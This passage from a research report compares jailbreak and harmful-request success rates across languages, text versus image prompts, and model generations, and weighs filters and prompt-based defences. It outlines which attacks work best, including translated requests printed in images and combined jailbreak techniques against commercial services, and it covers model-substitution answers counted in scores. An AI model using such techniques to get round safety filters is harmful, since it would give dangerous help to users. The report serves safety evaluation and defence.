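| Harm mainly in the image: other eight languages | 35.9% | 37.4% | 29.8% |
| **Gap in points** | −7.7 | −0.4 | 3.5 |

When the harm was in the text, the success rate fell by about two-thirds in English and Chinese and by half in the other languages. The gap also grew when measured as an odds ratio (from 1.1 to 1.3 to 1.8) and with Qwen-Guard's labels (from 3.8 to 7.9 to 12.7 points), so its growth does not depend on the choice of scale or judge.

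The image results changed even more. Qwen2-VL was safer in the other eight languages than in English and Chinese, but Qwen3-VL is less safe in them. From Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL, the image rate in those eight languages rose slightly while the text rate fell by almost 14 points. That would fit a loss of safety-by-failure if Qwen2.5-VL had become better at understanding images in those languages. Shi and colleagues expect more such losses as models improve.

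Bigger models tend to be safer in these tests. Attacks succeeded 54.8% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 38.2% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version. But the average model size was between 4.5 and 5 billion parameters in every generation, so size cannot explain the overall fall in attack success. An increase in false refusals can't explain it either. Qwen2-VL wrongly declined 0.7% of harmless questions in English and Chinese and 1.2% in the other languages, while Qwen3-VL wrongly declined 1.4% and 1.5%.

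The results for the larger models are less reassuring. Attacks using harmful text succeeded less often on Qwen3-VL 32B than on Qwen2.5-VL 72B in English and Chinese (14.3% vs. 23.7%), but more often in the other languages (34.7% vs. 26.5%). The comparison is complicated by the newer model being less than half the size of the older one, though size alone would not obviously explain why it is safer in one group of languages and less safe in the other.

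### The same English prompts, a generation later

Ford and colleagues put their 363 scenarios to four commercial models in mid-2025 and to the models' successors between October 2025 and January 2026. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford and colleagues report that attack success fell in three of the four families. However, their figures for the newer models combine English and Spanish, while those for the older models are for English only. Another paper on the same two generations, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, uses only English and finds that GPT and Claude got worse:

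| Family | Older model, English | Newer model, English and Spanish | Newer model, English, nine raters | Newer model, English, 12 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral | 62.4% | 41.2% | 50.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen | 38.6% | 33.4% | 31.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT | 19.2% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 26.6% |
| Claude | 10.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 19.1% |

Pixtral and Qwen improved in every version of the comparison. GPT improved or worsened depending on whether the rates include the three stricter American raters.

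Neither version is a fair comparison, because a different group of 17 people rated the older models. The statistical analysis in *Alignment Drift* lists 29 raters, the total of those 17 and the 12 who rated the newer models, so apparently nobody rated both generations. If the newer models' raters were stricter, those models would look worse than they are.

Much of GPT's apparent decline also comes from answers rated "mildly harmful". If only ratings of 3 or more are counted, GPT's rate falls from 15.2% to 12.7%, even with all 12 raters included. Claude's rate still rises, from 5.7% to 8.2%, while Pixtral's falls from 53.4% to 43.4% and Qwen's from 30.9% to 26.9%.

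A change in how GPT declines requests probably explains its pattern. Flat refusals made up 62.8% of ratings for GPT-4o but only 0.4% for GPT-5, whose cautious answers divided the raters. They also fell from 12.9% to 1.4% for Claude but rose from 31% to 40% for Qwen. *Alignment Drift* attributes Claude's low attack success rates to Claude refusing most often in both generations, but in the paper's own figures, GPT-4o refused most in the first generation and Qwen Omni in the second.

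Mistral's Pixtral Large is also bigger than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni accepts sound as well as images, unlike Qwen VL Plus, so neither successor is a simple update. The red-teamers also revised their prompts after refusals, which may have fitted the prompts to the older models' weaknesses and made the successors look safer.

### The gap between text and images

The channel comparison is sturdier, because the same people rated a model's answers to both the text and the image versions. These are the English rates, with nine raters for the newer models:

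| Family | Older model: text, images | Newer model: text, images | Text minus images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 30.1%, 8.4% | 17.7%, 18.6% | 21.7 → −0.9 |
| Claude | 14.3%, 7.0% | 11.6%, 10.9% | 7.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen | 31.9%, 45.4% | 30.5%, 31.9% | −13.5 → −1.4 |
| Pixtral | 63.6%, 61.2% | 55.4%, 45.5% | 2.4 → 9.9 |

The gap nearly vanished in three families, for different reasons. In Qwen, the image rate fell to match the text rate. In GPT, the text rate fell while the image rate more than doubled. With all 12 raters, both of GPT-5's rates rise to about 27% and remain almost equal, so the near-absence of a gap does not depend on the three stricter raters.

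Flat refusals were a major reason for GPT-4o's low image rate. Ford and colleagues estimate that, for the same scenario, its odds of refusing outright were about 7.6 times as high with an image as without one. GPT-5 gave almost no flat refusals in either channel, so the extra protection for images disappeared. The test included no harmless requests, so it does not show how many ordinary questions about images GPT-4o also refused.

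Pixtral shows how a gap can widen while both channels improve. Images became 16 points less effective against it and text only 8.

### What developers publish

Outside researchers have to reconstruct these comparisons because developers rarely publish them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, covers more languages than most academic tests of commercial models. It reports answers to harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian:

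| | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, no system prompt | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 5.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5, on claude.ai | 0.5% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, on claude.ai | 0.5% | 0.34% |

The main results pool all seven languages, which can hide a large gap between them. If each language had the same number of requests, a 5.3% average could mean 5.3% in every language, or 2% in six of them and 25% in the seventh. All seven are also major languages, so the results are weak evidence about Slovenian or Yoruba.

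The card's chapter on harmful requests has no section on requests in images, although the model accepts images. Its section on multimodal tasks reports tests of abilities such as reading charts. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. For speech, the *RedVox* survey found that few developers report safety tests in any language but English.

To compare languages and channels, readers would need the number of harmful answers, refusals, confused answers and false refusals for each combination. Developers that run multilingual tests presumably already have most of these numbers for text, so publishing them by language would take little extra work.

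### A model is not the same as a service

Fable 5.1 looks less safe than Fable 5 when both run without a system prompt, but the two look equally safe on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions. Neither result includes the separate filters that Anthropic runs in production. Such filters can screen the user's request, the model's reasoning or the finished answer.

Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filters. Shi and colleagues tested their 11 main models this way, so their results reflect the models' own training. A test through a company's service usually measures the model and its filters together.

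Filters can create a language gap even when the model has none, and testing the model alone would not reveal it. If a model gives harmful answers to a share $m$ of requests and its filter misses a share $q$ of those answers, users receive harmful answers to a share $mq$ of requests. Suppose $m$ is 5% in both English and Slovenian, but $q$ is 10% in English and 60% in Slovenian. Users then receive harmful answers to 0.5% of requests in English and 3% in Slovenian.

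A service may answer with a different model from the one requested. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests, Fable 5's safeguards sometimes passed a task to the older Claude Opus 4.8. One testing company counted the replacement answers as Fable 5's. Another published two sets of scores, one that included the replacement answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

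These tests also show a drawback of strict filters. The second company found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic later adjusted the biology filters to reduce false alarms, according to its page on *Claude Fable 5.2*. None of these figures shows whether harmless questions in Hindi or Arabic set off the filters more often than English ones.

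### How much services differ

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to get past the complete safeguards of commercial services. In June and July 2026, the researchers, who work with the AI risk nonprofit FAR.AI, tested requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They used 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and another 500 chosen by an expert. A combination counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests about at least one type of threat.

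| Service | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Up to about 0.3% of the combinations could work even though 1,000 random attempts found none. The automated grader also missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified. If a combination succeeded 90% of the time, a grader with that error rate would record a success rate of only about 69%, which is below the threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

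Newer versions did not always do better here. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But for the other types of threat, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of investment in layered defences. The test cannot separate the effects of individual layers because it records only the whole service's output. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute also found that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

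These results do not show whether the strongest services have closed their language and image gaps. Timm and colleagues included translation and turning text into an image among the techniques they combined, but they report their main results by service and type of threat. They also allowed only one such transformation per combination, because models often could not make sense of several at once. The test therefore seems to leave out translated requests printed in images, the condition in which Derner and Batistič found the highest success rates.

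### Can a prompt fix the problem?

Adding instructions to a prompt is cheaper than retraining a model. Shi and colleagues tested three such defences:

- The XSafety prompt tells the model to think in English before answering in the user's language.
- Self-Exam asks the model whether its own answer is harmful and replaces the answer with a refusal if it says yes.
- Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) adds a sentence to the user's request. The version tested asks for a thorough response.

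The first two lowered attack success slightly. Self-Exam worked best, so Shi and colleagues also tried it on Gemini 3. The success rate fell from 19.7% to 16.7% in English and Chinese and from 25.3% to 19.7% in the other languages. The improvement was modest, but it cut the language gap from 5.7 points to 3.0. If the model's answers were otherwise the same, Gemini 3 still let through 85% of its harmful answers in English and Chinese and 78% in the other languages. Self-Exam also needs an extra call to the model for every answer.

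DPP backfired on Qwen3-VL, raising the attack success rate by 73.5% in English and Chinese and by 52.4% in the other languages. Applied to the model's average rates, these increases would take it from about 25% to 43% in English and Chinese and from 33% to 50% in the others. The language gap would shrink by more than a point, even though the model had become far more dangerous in every language. This is probably because asking for a thorough response makes a model more likely to comply, and nothing in this version mentions safety.

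Anthropic's results suggest that prompts can do much more. On claude.ai, the system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's harmful answers from 5.3% to 0.5%, while false refusals rose from zero to 0.34%. However, Anthropic deliberately graded strictly, and many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included practical details. A system prompt may be especially good at preventing such borderline answers. The requests also differed from those in *Lingua-SafetyBench*, and Anthropic controls both the model's training and the prompt.

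Shi and colleagues give no false refusal rates for the three defences. This omission matters most for Self-Exam, which can only add refusals. If it cuts harmful answers in Finnish by also rejecting many ordinary Finnish answers, the smaller language gap does not justify the loss.

### Training in more languages

Safety training in every language, the most direct remedy for a language gap, does not necessarily narrow it. In *The Language Barrier*, translated safety examples widened the gap because they helped high-resource languages more. *LASA* had a better result in Swahili without using any Swahili examples.

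Neither result shows how many harmless requests the model would refuse in those languages. Even without added defences, all seven groups of models in *Lingua-SafetyBench* had higher false refusal rates outside English and Chinese. The average was 2.8%, compared with 1.9% in English and Chinese:

| Models | False refusals, English and Chinese | False refusals, other eight languages |
|---|---|---|
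| Gemma 3 | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen, three generations | 0.7–1.4% | 1.2–1.5% |

The difference is small for most of these models, though clearly not for Gemma 3. A well-trained model therefore doesn't have to refuse many more harmless requests in other languages.

### Training and filters for images

Developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests in images. Comparing model generations cannot show how well this works, because companies change the image encoder, the language model and the training data at the same time. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model to refuse the same harmful requests in English, typed for one copy and printed in images for the other. Testing both copies in languages left out of the training, such as Slovenian, would show whether refusals learned from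 English images carry over to images in those languages.

Another option is to extract the words from an image and check them with a text filter before the model answers. In the image-dominant half of *Lingua-SafetyBench*, two-thirds of the images contain printed words. If a filter caught every harmful phrase in them, the average attack success rate would fall from 32.3% to about 7%. The remaining harmful answers would all come from images without words, which the filter cannot check.

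A real filter would catch less, and probably less in some languages than in others. Suppose the software reads 95% of harmful English phrases correctly and the filter recognises 90% of those as harmful. Together they would catch about 86%, but if the figures for Arabic were 70% and 60%, they would catch only 42%. Also passing the extracted words to the model could backfire, because a model that had been safe only because it misread requests would now read them correctly.

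The filter could also block harmless images, such as a photographed medicine label or a screenshot of a news report about a bombing. Shi and colleagues tested false refusals with typed questions and matching pictures, so their rates do not cover this kind of error. Developers would need to test the filter on images of harmless text in every language they support.
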